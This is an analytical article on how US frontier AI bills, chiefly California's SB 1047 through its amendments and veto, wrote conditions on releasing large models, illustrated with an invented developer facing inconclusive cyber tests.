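# Deployment conditions in US frontier AI bills and what became of them

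## What a deployment condition is and how a US bill can write one

A deployment condition is a clause in a law that makes it unlawful to release an artificial intelligence model unless someone has first found, done or approved something. Drug manufacturers face a similar condition, since they may not sell a medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. AI companies need no comparable approval to release a model. Since 2023, legislators in California, New York and Congress have introduced bills that would set deployment conditions for the most capable models. California's legislature passed one in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed another in 2025, but its release prohibition was removed in a deal to get the governor to sign it. Congress had enacted none by October 2026.

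"Deployment" in these bills means making a model available to others or putting it to use. The bills differ on whether use inside the developer's own company counts.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

The bills concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at the leading edge of capability. A statute needs a firmer test than "leading edge", so most drafters count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications). California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

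Bills use training compute as a proxy for capability because nobody can observe what a model can do before it exists. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, made this argument in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing. He wrote that average performance rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any single task is harder to predict. By his account, the largest models of the day had probably used about 10^25 operations and showed warning signs, but did not yet have dangerous capabilities. Substantially larger models might have them, and developers would have to test them to find out. The threshold therefore marked where testing had to start, and Wiener did not claim that every model above it was dangerous. It also matched the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers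 of large models to report to the federal government.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that any such compute threshold would be obsolete within a year, and that size is a poor guide to danger because a small model can present greater risks than a large one. The second objection seems right, but it is weaker against using compute to decide when to begin testing than against using it to measure danger. Even as a trigger for testing, a compute threshold would miss a small, dangerous model. SB 1047 partly addressed the first objection by also covering models with similar benchmark performance. The committee then asked who would decide which benchmarks counted.

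Later bills kept the threshold and added to it. The version of New York's RAISE Act in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) adds a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covers smaller models that a developer trains on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation, if the compute for them costs more than $5 million. California's 2025 statute SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computation a developer uses for later fine-tuning. It also requires a state department to review the definitions every year and consider whether a developer can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify the result.

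Federal drafters have been warier of letting officials change which models a bill covers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but only a joint resolution of Congress could bring it into force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better methods produce equally capable models with less compute.

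### Six kinds of clause

An invented company, called the example developer here, has annual revenue of $20 billion and has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of $400 million. Its tests were inconclusive about whether the model could enable a major cyberattack. Whether the company may release the model depends on the kind of clause in force. The table lists six kinds in simplified wording. "Critical harm" and "catastrophic risk" are the statutory terms for mass casualties or very large damage, and each bill sets its own thresholds.

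| Kind of clause | Model wording | What the example developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer determination | A developer shall not release a frontier model until it certifies that it can reasonably exclude a dangerous capability. | It cannot honestly certify, so it tests further or holds the model back. |
| Risk prohibition | A developer shall not release a frontier model if release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. | It judges the remaining risk itself and releases if it thinks the risk reasonable. |
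| Evaluation requirement | A developer shall not release a frontier model until it has submitted the model to the federal evaluator. | It submits the model and may then release, whatever the evaluator finds. |
| Licence | A developer shall not release a frontier model without a licence from the agency. | It waits for the agency, which can refuse. |
| Publication duty | A developer shall publish its risk assessment before or when it releases a frontier model. | It publishes the unclear result and releases. |
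| Stop power | The Secretary may suspend a frontier model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. | It releases, and withdraws the model if the Secretary makes the finding. |

Uncertainty about a model works against the developer under a developer determination and against the state under a risk prohibition. If the company has to certify that it can exclude a capability, an inconclusive test keeps the model off the market. If the law forbids only unreasonable risk, the company can judge the risk itself and release the model, and the attorney general then has to persuade a court that the judgement was wrong. A bill can use both, as California's SB 1047 did. Under that bill, a developer unable to make a "positive safety determination" could still release the model with safeguards if no unreasonable risk remained.

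Under a licensing requirement, the company needs a public authority's approval before it can deploy a model, so a delay blocks deployment just as a refusal would. Under a stop power, the company can lawfully deploy the model until an official acts to stop it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill contains a licensing scheme, but the licences are for the private auditors who would examine the largest developers, not for the models. The bill would also forbid a large developer to deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This is formally a condition on release, but the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people and involves no judgement about safety.

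A duty to publish a report is also formally a deployment condition, because releasing a model without the report breaks the law. But a developer can satisfy it with a truthful report, even if the findings are bad.

### Five choices in every clause

Whichever kind of condition they choose, drafters have to specify what triggers the clause, who decides whether it is met, by what standard and when, and what happens after a breach.

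Compute is often only part of the trigger. AGORA's text of SB 53 gives every frontier model developer some duties and places heavier ones on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would apply independent verification only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The example developer is well above both revenue thresholds, but a $400 million training run does not establish whether its total AI spending is high enough for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

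A developer, an official, or a court after the fact can decide whether a model meets the condition, and many bills mix these. SB 1047 left the decision to the developer but required it to certify its finding under penalty of perjury. The RAISE Act's prohibition did not assign the decision to anyone, so in practice the company decides first, and a judge decides later if the attorney general sues.

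The standard sets how much risk is too much and which harms count. Requiring a developer to "reasonably exclude" a capability is more demanding than prohibiting "unreasonable risk." Auditors under the FRONTIER Act would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass even if it were quite dangerous. The definition of the harm can matter just as much. SB 1047 as introduced covered a model that people could use to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk when the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The example developer worries that its model might help human attackers, which clearly fits the first definition but may fall outside the second.

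The bills differ in when their duties apply. SB 1047 imposed duties before training began and before "commercial, public, or widespread use". The U.S. Senate bill applies when a developer gives access to a system outside its own custody, and SB 53's release duties apply when a developer makes a model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. In AGORA's text of New York's RAISE Act, "deploy" includes the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that used a model for its own work for six months before selling it would trigger the New York clause at the start of that period and the Senate clause at the end.

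SB 1047 capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. For the example developer, the cap would be $40 million if only compute is counted. The Senate bill sets no maximum and a minimum of $1 million for each day of violation, so the penalty would reach $40 million within forty days. Some bills also let a court order the developer to stop.

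### Finishing a test, passing it, and publishing a report

A bill can require a developer to finish testing a model before release, require that the model pass those tests, or require the developer to publish a report. Accounts of these bills often treat these different requirements as one.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a developer may not deploy a model unless it participates in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and hands over what the Secretary requests, which may include code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The programme offers testing and gives each participant a formal report on the results. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a Biometric Update news report, described the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for government testing before the models could reach the market. Many readers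 would take that to mean more than the text requires. The bill does not expressly require developers to wait for the tests to finish, so a cooperative developer could apparently deploy while the department was still working. The bill also sets no pass mark, leaving that question for later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing.

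SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, and to summarise the assessments and their results in its report at release. This is presumably why Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, files the law under "testing requirement". But the law doesn't require a model to achieve any particular result. The developer decides whether to deploy, bound only by the commitments it wrote into its own framework.

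The three requirements would affect the example developer differently. It has finished its tests, has not clearly passed them, and could publish a report tomorrow.

### From introduction to law

The wording of a clause can change at every stage of the legislative process, so a claim about what a bill requires needs to include the date of the version it describes.

In California, a bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one house and then the other, and it can be amended along the way. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047: the original of 7 February 2024, ten amended texts, and the final one of 3 September. Some of the changes were large. For example, a California State Assembly committee proposed removing a provision called the limited duty exemption and adding third-party audits from 2028. Once both houses pass a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it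 as it stands. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to the law firm Foley (2024). The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does.

New York's governor can take longer to act on a bill. The constitution allows ten days, or thirty when the legislature is out of session, but the period begins only when the legislature sends the bill over. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that the sponsor of a bill like the RAISE Act, which passed the Senate first, can have it held until the governor calls for it. A bill that passes in June can wait until December, and the parties use the time to bargain.

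The bargaining usually produces an agreement that the governor will sign the bill and legislative leaders will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes it. Reinvent Albany, a government reform group, gives a hypothetical example in its guide *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023). The legislature votes to cut a campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000, and the governor signs on condition that a later bill sets it at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 until the later bill takes effect. The talks are closed to the public. The agreement is apparently not legally binding, though the group knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed. Critics quoted in New York Focus' *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (2024) said that some of Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments had undermined the bills' basic intent.

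The RAISE Act went through this process. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the compromise replaced much of its text with language similar to California's. Anyone who looks the law up on AGORA could mistake the earlier text for the amended law, because the page gives an enactment date of 19 December 2025 but shows the wording the legislature passed in June, including the release prohibition.

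In Congress, a bill goes first to committee, and most never leave it. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Congress can also override state law, which lawyers call preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws standing, while a federal ceiling displaces them. The FRONTIER Act would impose a ceiling on some subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could not place new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the clause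 targets. The example developer would have to follow both federal rules and any stricter state rules under a floor, but under a ceiling it could disregard state rules on the covered subjects, even if the federal rules were weaker.

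## California's SB 1047 as introduced: the positive safety determination

Three advocacy groups sponsored Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill cleared two Senate committees in April 2024, according to Weil (2024) in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*. It drew little notice until that spring, when a burst of objections spread across Twitter and Substack, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*

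A developer that made a positive safety determination about its model was exempt from most of the bill's duties. The developer made this determination itself, and no state official had to agree with it before the model was released.

### What a developer had to rule out

The bill applied to "covered models", a term legislators redefined within weeks. The February text from the State of California tied the compute threshold to the year 2024. By 8 April the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was by then titled, covered any model above 10^26 operations, whatever the year. Its alternative test, based on benchmarks, now covered any model likely to match what 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. Because training methods improve, developers need less compute each year to match a 2024 model, so the benchmark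 test would have covered models that were increasingly cheap to train.

A covered model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to enable any of these harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
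- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would be criminal if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model. A model that only repeated what a search engine could find would not meet this test. But the comparison was with having access to no covered model, so a developer apparently could not excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model offered the same help.

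The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, asked Wiener to remove the $500 million figure in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It thought the figure was too high and very hard to assess in early testing. The second objection was reasonable, because a test can show that a model finds and exploits a flaw in a water utility's software, but it can't easily show whether the damage would come to $400 million or $600 million.

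To make a positive safety determination, a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The test was stricter than it may sound because the developer also had to allow for a reasonable margin for safety and for possible modifications after training.

One requirement of the determination was a "reasonable margin for safety", so a model that came close to having a hazardous capability would not qualify. The bill gave no figure for how large that margin had to be.

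The developer also had to consider what the model could do if somebody changed it after training, by training it further, giving it new tools or data, combining it with other software or removing its safeguards. A developer could not make a positive safety determination just because the model refused to help with hacking, if someone else could remove the refusals. A capability counted even if it appeared only when outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

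### Certifying a model before training

Before training a covered model, a developer had to work out whether it could already make the determination, and had to incorporate "covered guidance" in doing so. This meant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards agency) and a new state office, along with industry best practice and standards that outside experts or standards bodies recognised.

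A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the bill let it make the determination if the planned model would perform worse, on every relevant benchmark, than a model already thought safe. The comparison model could be one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks" hazardous capabilities, or another covered model with its own determination. The 8 April text added that the planned model must not have greater general capability than the comparison model. It is unclear whether a developer could rely on any other grounds. The comparison might have helped a company building a large model that lagged well behind the leaders, but not one trying to build the most capable model in the world.

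Under the bill, a developer that made the determination had to send the state a certificate explaining its basis, under penalty of perjury. It could then train and release the model without the special safeguards, the mandatory tests or the release restriction. It still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them and periodically review its procedures.

### Training and releasing without a determination

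The Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would be unable to make the determination before training. The bill let those developers train their models anyway, but imposed duties on them before training, after training, and before release.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model's weights from theft, including by sophisticated state-level hackers, and be able to shut the model down completely. It also had to implement the covered guidance and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability. The developer therefore set its own pass mark, but had to set it before seeing any results. It could revise the protocol later if it sent the state the new version within ten business days. The tests had to take into account possible fine-tuning by outside experts trying to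 demonstrate dangerous abilities, and the protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after these steps.

Under the bill, the developer would test the model after training. If the results were good enough, it could make the positive safety determination at that point and would no longer have to follow the remaining safeguards. It would then have to file a certificate with its methods and results no later than 30 days after release. The state might therefore first see the test results when the public was already using the model.

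If the results were not good enough, the developer could still release the model. Before any "commercial, public, or widespread use", it had to:

- put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm
- ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace any critical harm to the model and the user responsible
- set reasonable requirements for other companies that built on the model
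- refrain from release if there remained an unreasonable risk that an individual could use the hazardous capabilities of the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm.

A developer could release a model that had failed a test, but only if the developer had added the required safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. The committee likewise wrote in its analysis that the bill did not prohibit widespread use of a model without a determination, but did prohibit release at an unreasonable level of risk.

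The ban on starting training covered the risk that "the covered model itself" might cause a critical harm, but the ban on release mentioned only the risk from an individual using the model. Read literally, the release clause did not require a developer to withhold a model because it might act dangerously on its own. The omission may have been a drafting slip, since the definition of hazardous capability included autonomous damage.

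The bill would have required a developer that released a model without a positive safety determination to certify its compliance every year, in a certificate signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate had to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, the test results, and the risk that the company's own protocol would not prevent harm.

### When a determination proved wrong

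A developer that relied on an "unreasonable" determination would still have had all the duties the determination was supposed to remove. If it had trained and released the model without safeguards, it would already have been in breach.

A determination was unreasonable if the developer had reached the wrong answer because it ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a reasonably foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk or weakness counted as reasonably foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the new state office, or an independent body cited by one of those two agencies had identified it by the time of release. A developer that missed a danger nobody had yet noticed would apparently keep its exemption. But the bill did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company's determination could in principle be unreasonable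 because of a risk that only a rival knew about.

The definition also left out dangers that only the developer had found. If a company knew about such a danger and still certified the model before training, the remedy would presumably have been the perjury penalty.

In the March and April texts, legislators added some protection for good-faith errors. A developer that made one counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had the required safeguards. Because of the deadline, the clause would not cover an error discovered after a year of public use, and the developer would have to argue that its determination had been reasonable when it made it.

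### What the Frontier Model Division could do

The bill would create a Frontier Model Division within California's Department of Technology to receive the certificates, protocols and incident reports. The division could publish summaries of the annual certificates, advise the attorney general about possible violations, charge fees to cover its costs, and accredit private companies to certify that developers followed its standards. It would also appoint a committee to advise the governor on when an AI emergency might justify using the state's emergency powers.

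Under the February bill, developers had to file certificates with the division but did not have to wait for an answer. The division could not reject a certificate, test a model itself or delay a release. Only the attorney general could bring a case under the bill.

The bill required developers without a positive safety determination to implement the division's guidance, and their protocols had to meet any further criteria in it. The division could therefore have raised the standard for all of these developers, even though it had no say over any particular model.

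The Judiciary Committee wanted stronger oversight and suggested that Wiener give the division and the attorney general a larger role, perhaps with audits by government or accredited private auditors. The Future of Life Institute recommended letting the division audit developers or requiring independent audits, arguing that large technology companies should not be "grading their own homework".

### The example developer under the February text

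By Wiener's estimate for the largest models of early 2024, the example developer's model would have used about thirty times as much training compute as any existing model. The company could hardly have claimed beforehand that the model would perform worse than a known safe model, so it would have had to put the safeguards and protocol in place before training began.

If its cyber tests were inconclusive, the company could not make a positive safety determination after training either. It could run more tests or go straight to deciding whether to release the model. It might keep the weights on its own servers, block requests to write attack software, monitor accounts for misuse and cut off suspicious users. If it concluded that the remaining risk was reasonable, it could launch the model that day. It would report its doubts in the annual certificate, and the attorney general could sue if he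 thought the company had misjudged the risk.

The determination was therefore less of a barrier than its definition suggests. A company had to meet the strict "reasonably exclude" standard only to escape the extra duties. Without the determination, it could still release a model under the looser "unreasonable risk" standard.

### The objection that nobody can certify an untrained model

The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition told the Judiciary Committee that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". The coalition argued that developers have to train a model before they can test it, but the bill would not let them train it until they had made a determination based on tests. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, similarly complained about companies certifying safety before they had begun testing.

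The committee answered, correctly, that this misread the bill. A developer had to determine before training whether it could make the finding, but one that could not was still allowed to train the model with safeguards. It was an easy mistake, though, because the bill required every developer to start by considering a finding that few could make.

The California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024 dealt with this mainly by changing the labels. It renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption", kept almost the same definition, and said that a developer "may" determine whether its model qualified, instead of the earlier "shall". The amendments also narrowed the covered guidance, which the coalition had called too vague to follow. They dropped standards recognised by academic and nonprofit experts or set by standards bodies, and kept official guidance and industry practice.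 Wiener had defended the open-ended version, arguing that nobody could yet specify every appropriate guideline for a field that was still changing.

Even after testing a highly capable model, a developer might be unable to make the finding. Ball (2024), in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, a policy analyst's email published by the blog Marginal Revolution, argued that the bill required developers to guarantee that their models had no hazardous capability, and that this is very hard to do for a general-purpose tool. "Guarantee" overstates the standard, which was to reasonably exclude such a capability, and the bill covered only help with mass casualties or comparable damage. But Ball's point has some force, because a list of tests can rule out less as models become more capable and people can modify them in more ways.

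### The dispute over perjury

Critics said the perjury clause would punish developers for being wrong about the future. Lengerich wrote, "If you get your future prediction wrong, you might go to jail." Chamber of Progress warned that companies would have to imagine every harmful use of any app built on their model, and could face perjury charges if they failed.

These claims are wrong about perjury. In California, perjury means wilfully stating something material that one knows to be false. An executive who sincerely believed the certificate would not be guilty even if the model later turned out to be dangerous. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the meaning of perjury and the level of confidence the bill required among the points that opponents had misrepresented.

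The clause could still have deterred a cautious company from certifying, even when it had good grounds to. A company's staff often disagree about test results, and an executive might worry about signing a sworn statement when a prosecutor could later find an engineer's email expressing doubts. "Reasonably exclude" is also a vague standard to swear to.

In the February text, perjury applied only to the certificate filed before training, so a company could avoid it by forgoing the determination and accepting the extra duties. The 16 April amendments extended the penalty to the annual certificates of companies that had no determination, so these companies could no longer avoid a sworn statement. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), and the governor later vetoed the bill.

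### Open-weight models and later modification

Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and change them. The bill and most of its critics called these models "open source". In the week the bill was introduced, Ball claimed in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that it would effectively outlaw all new open-source AI models. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected that the shutdown requirement would discourage anyone from developing them. Meta, which released open-weight models, later wrote to lawmakers that the bill would jeopardise such models and relied on "standards that do not exist" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

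Ball's claim was too broad, because the bill did not cover models below the threshold, and a developer could publish the weights of a covered model if it could exclude hazardous capabilities even after modification. But the objection was serious for a dangerous model. If the example developer published its weights, it could no longer block requests, monitor users or withdraw the model. Anyone could remove the safeguards, and both the determination and the ban on release took account of what modified versions could do. The company could attach conditions to its licence, but a criminal would ignore them. With the same inconclusive cyber tests, the company might be allowed to sell access to the model but not to release its weights.

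Supporters could reply that this is the correct result, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates more risk and is irreversible. Whether that risk outweighs the benefits of open-weight models to researchers and small companies depends partly on how likely the catastrophic harms are, and the two sides disagreed about that from the start.

The shutdown duty was ambiguous because the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person", which could mean the developer or anyone at all. Under the first reading, an open-weight company could comply by switching off its own machines. Under the second, it would have had to switch off copies around the world, which would be impossible. The Judiciary Committee's summary of the duty referred to "all computers and storage devices" and left out the limiting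 words, so it is understandable that opponents also read the duty as covering every copy.

Chamber of Progress also objected that the bill would hurt competition by entrenching the largest developers. The determination and most of the duties applied to original models but not to derivatives, so a startup could more easily build on an existing company's model than train a rival one.

Wiener answered the general charge that the bill would harm innovation by saying that its duties would fall on very few developers, whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and that most startups would have no new duties. This was reasonably accurate in 2024, though the benchmark test would have widened the bill's coverage as training became cheaper. He also said that the bill followed practices the leading companies had developed themselves, and the Judiciary Committee supported him on this. Seven companies,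 including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their systems before release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. These examples show that companies could do the testing, but they are weaker evidence that a company could honestly certify afterwards that a dangerous capability was absent.

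## How SB 1047's condition was rewritten and then vetoed

Between April and September 2024, California legislators replaced SB 1047's positive safety determination with a prohibition on using or releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The table shows the changed wording in the two provisions that mattered most for release.

| Version | What the developer had to show | When it had to hold the model back |
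|---|---|---|
| 16 April | To earn an exemption, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Without an exemption, it had to "refrain" from release if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual "may be able to use" the model to cause a critical harm |
| 5 June | To earn an exemption, that it could "provide reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability | As before |
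| 20 June | That its safety protocol gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, with no exemption available | It could not release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm |
| Enrolled, 3 September | That it had taken "reasonable care" | It could not use or release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm |

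### A lower bar for the exemption

The April amendments had renamed the determination a limited duty exemption but left the test almost unchanged. The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 changed the test to require reasonable assurance, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. This made the exemption easier to get, and it also made release easier because the release clause did not apply to exempt models. The bill does not record who asked for the new wording, but the change partly addressed Ball's complaint that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety.

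The June text also dropped the benchmark test for covered models and added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than that and fall outside the bill, so its coverage would tend to narrow over time.

### The Assembly committee removes the exemption

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

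The committee gave two reasons, and neither is very strong. It quoted with approval the California Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" complaint, but a developer that could not make the finding before training had always been free to train with safeguards. It also argued that the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. But Wiener had defended the threshold as the point where testing should start, which would make a model that passed its tests a good candidate for an exemption. The Chamber had complained about the exemption, but the change left developers with more duties.

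The committee also tightened the release clause. It consulted a dictionary and found that "refrain" arguably meant only that a developer should try its best not to release a dangerous model, so it replaced the word with a plain prohibition. The new clause also covered harm that the model itself might cause, which closed the gap in the February text.

From 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited private auditor before using or releasing a model. This was the closest SB 1047 came to requiring outside approval, though the committee denied that the bill created a state licensing regime. The auditor would have certified compliance with the bill, not the safety of the model, but could have delayed a launch by withholding the certificate. Foley & Lardner's summary of the 3 July text lists the certificate as an annual duty. By the time the bill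 was enrolled, it required yearly audits from 2026 but did not make release depend on them.

### Whether removing the exemption added any safety

Some people who otherwise liked the bill thought that removing the exemption made compliance more expensive without making anyone safer. They were right that it raised costs, because after June a company training a large but unremarkable model could no longer avoid the safeguards, the protocol and the annual certificate by certifying beforehand that the model would be weaker than one already thought safe. A company at the frontier would have had to take these steps before training anyway, but it could no longer drop them once its tests found no problems.

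Removing the exemption in June added little safety for models that really were harmless, but it helped in cases where an exemption would have been mistaken. If a company certified its model before training, skipped the security measures and then found a dangerous capability, somebody might already have stolen the weights. The good-faith error clause would have required the company to stop operating the model, but that would not have stopped anyone from using a stolen copy. Exempt models also escaped the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After June, the bill applied that rule to every covered model.

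The value of this change depends on how often developers would have been wrong. A comparison with a weaker model seems fairly safe for a company well behind the leaders. Relying on clean test results is less safe for the most capable model in the world, since later users may find abilities that the tests missed. A narrower amendment could have kept the exemption for lagging companies, where it saved the most money for the least risk, and removed it for the rest.

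### Anthropic's proposal and the August amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning lawsuits over a company's precautions before any harm had occurred. The company argued that safety practice for frontier models was still a matter of original research, and that a state agency could easily require the wrong thing. As evidence, it said that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

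Anthropic proposed that each large developer write and publish a safety plan, and that the state have no say over its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could sue only if a company had no plan, failed to follow its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would help decide whether the company was liable. This would have replaced most of SB 1047's release condition with a duty to publish a plan, backed by liability.

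The Appropriations Committee accepted part of the proposal in mid-August. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" made release easier because the test became how the developer behaved, rather than how confident it could be in the result. A company that tested its model as thoroughly as possible but still did not know whether it was dangerous might fail the first standard and meet the second. Anthropic had proposed reasonable care only as a test of liability after a catastrophe, but the enrolled bill also applied it to the duties before training and release. Brookings expected the change to reduce rigour about safety but increase legal certainty, since courts have applied the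 reasonable care standard for hundreds of years. It also thought opponents' false claims about having to "prove" safety had probably helped to remove the tougher standard.

The rewrite removed the Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic had asked, and gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The agency would issue rules for auditors and update the compute thresholds, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve the threshold changes. The spring text had required developers to implement the division's guidance, but the rewrite required them only to "consider" the agency's. The state could therefore no longer raise safety standards for all developers through guidance.

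It is less clear how far the amendments limited lawsuits before harm. Brookings reported that the attorney general could now sue only when a critical harm was imminent or had already occurred, but Anthropic warned that the attorney general could still seek a court order to enforce any part of the bill before anything had gone wrong. The enrolled text supports Anthropic's reading, because it limits the main civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat but places no such limit on injunctions. The attorney general could therefore still have asked a court to enforce the release prohibition before a disaster.

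In June, the prohibition covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final version replaced "can" with "will" and "enable" with "materially enable". This made release easier, because a model can do many things that nobody will ever use it for. Anthropic's detailed list of requests did not include the change.

The other change extended the prohibition to a company's own use of its model. Foley & Lardner had noted that the July text restricted only commercial and public use, and was unsure how it would affect in-house models. Anthropic worried instead that the bill could be read as stopping outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. The enrolled bill exempted use exclusively for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The prohibition covered all other use, so a company could not use a dangerous model on its own software,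 even if it kept the model from the public.

### The enrolled clause and the example developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. It would have required a developer, before using or releasing a covered model, to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. A separate subsection would have prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

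That subsection did not mention reasonable care. Under a literal reading, a company that took every sensible precaution could still have broken the law if its model carried an unreasonable risk that the company had failed to detect. A court might well have avoided this result by judging the risk on what the company could have known at the time, but the text neither required nor ruled out that approach.

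The bill clearly covers the example developer's model, which has three times the required compute and four times the required cost. The developer could not tell from its tests whether the model would enable a major cyberattack, so the definition of that harm matters. The final bill counted an attack on critical infrastructure only if the model conducted it or gave "precise instructions" for it, and if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. General coaching in hacking would probably not count, nor would information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The developer might therefore narrow its question to whether the model could plan or carry out a specific attack on, say, a power grid.

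If the answer is still unclear, the company can add safeguards, decide that the remaining risk is reasonable and launch the model without anyone's permission, as it could have under the February text. Within 30 days it must send the attorney general a statement that includes the outcome of its assessment.

If the attorney general sued, the court would consider how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, how carefully it had investigated the risk, and how its precautions compared with those of companies with similar models. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison could hurt the example developer if a rival had run longer cyber tests, and help it if the whole industry was careless.

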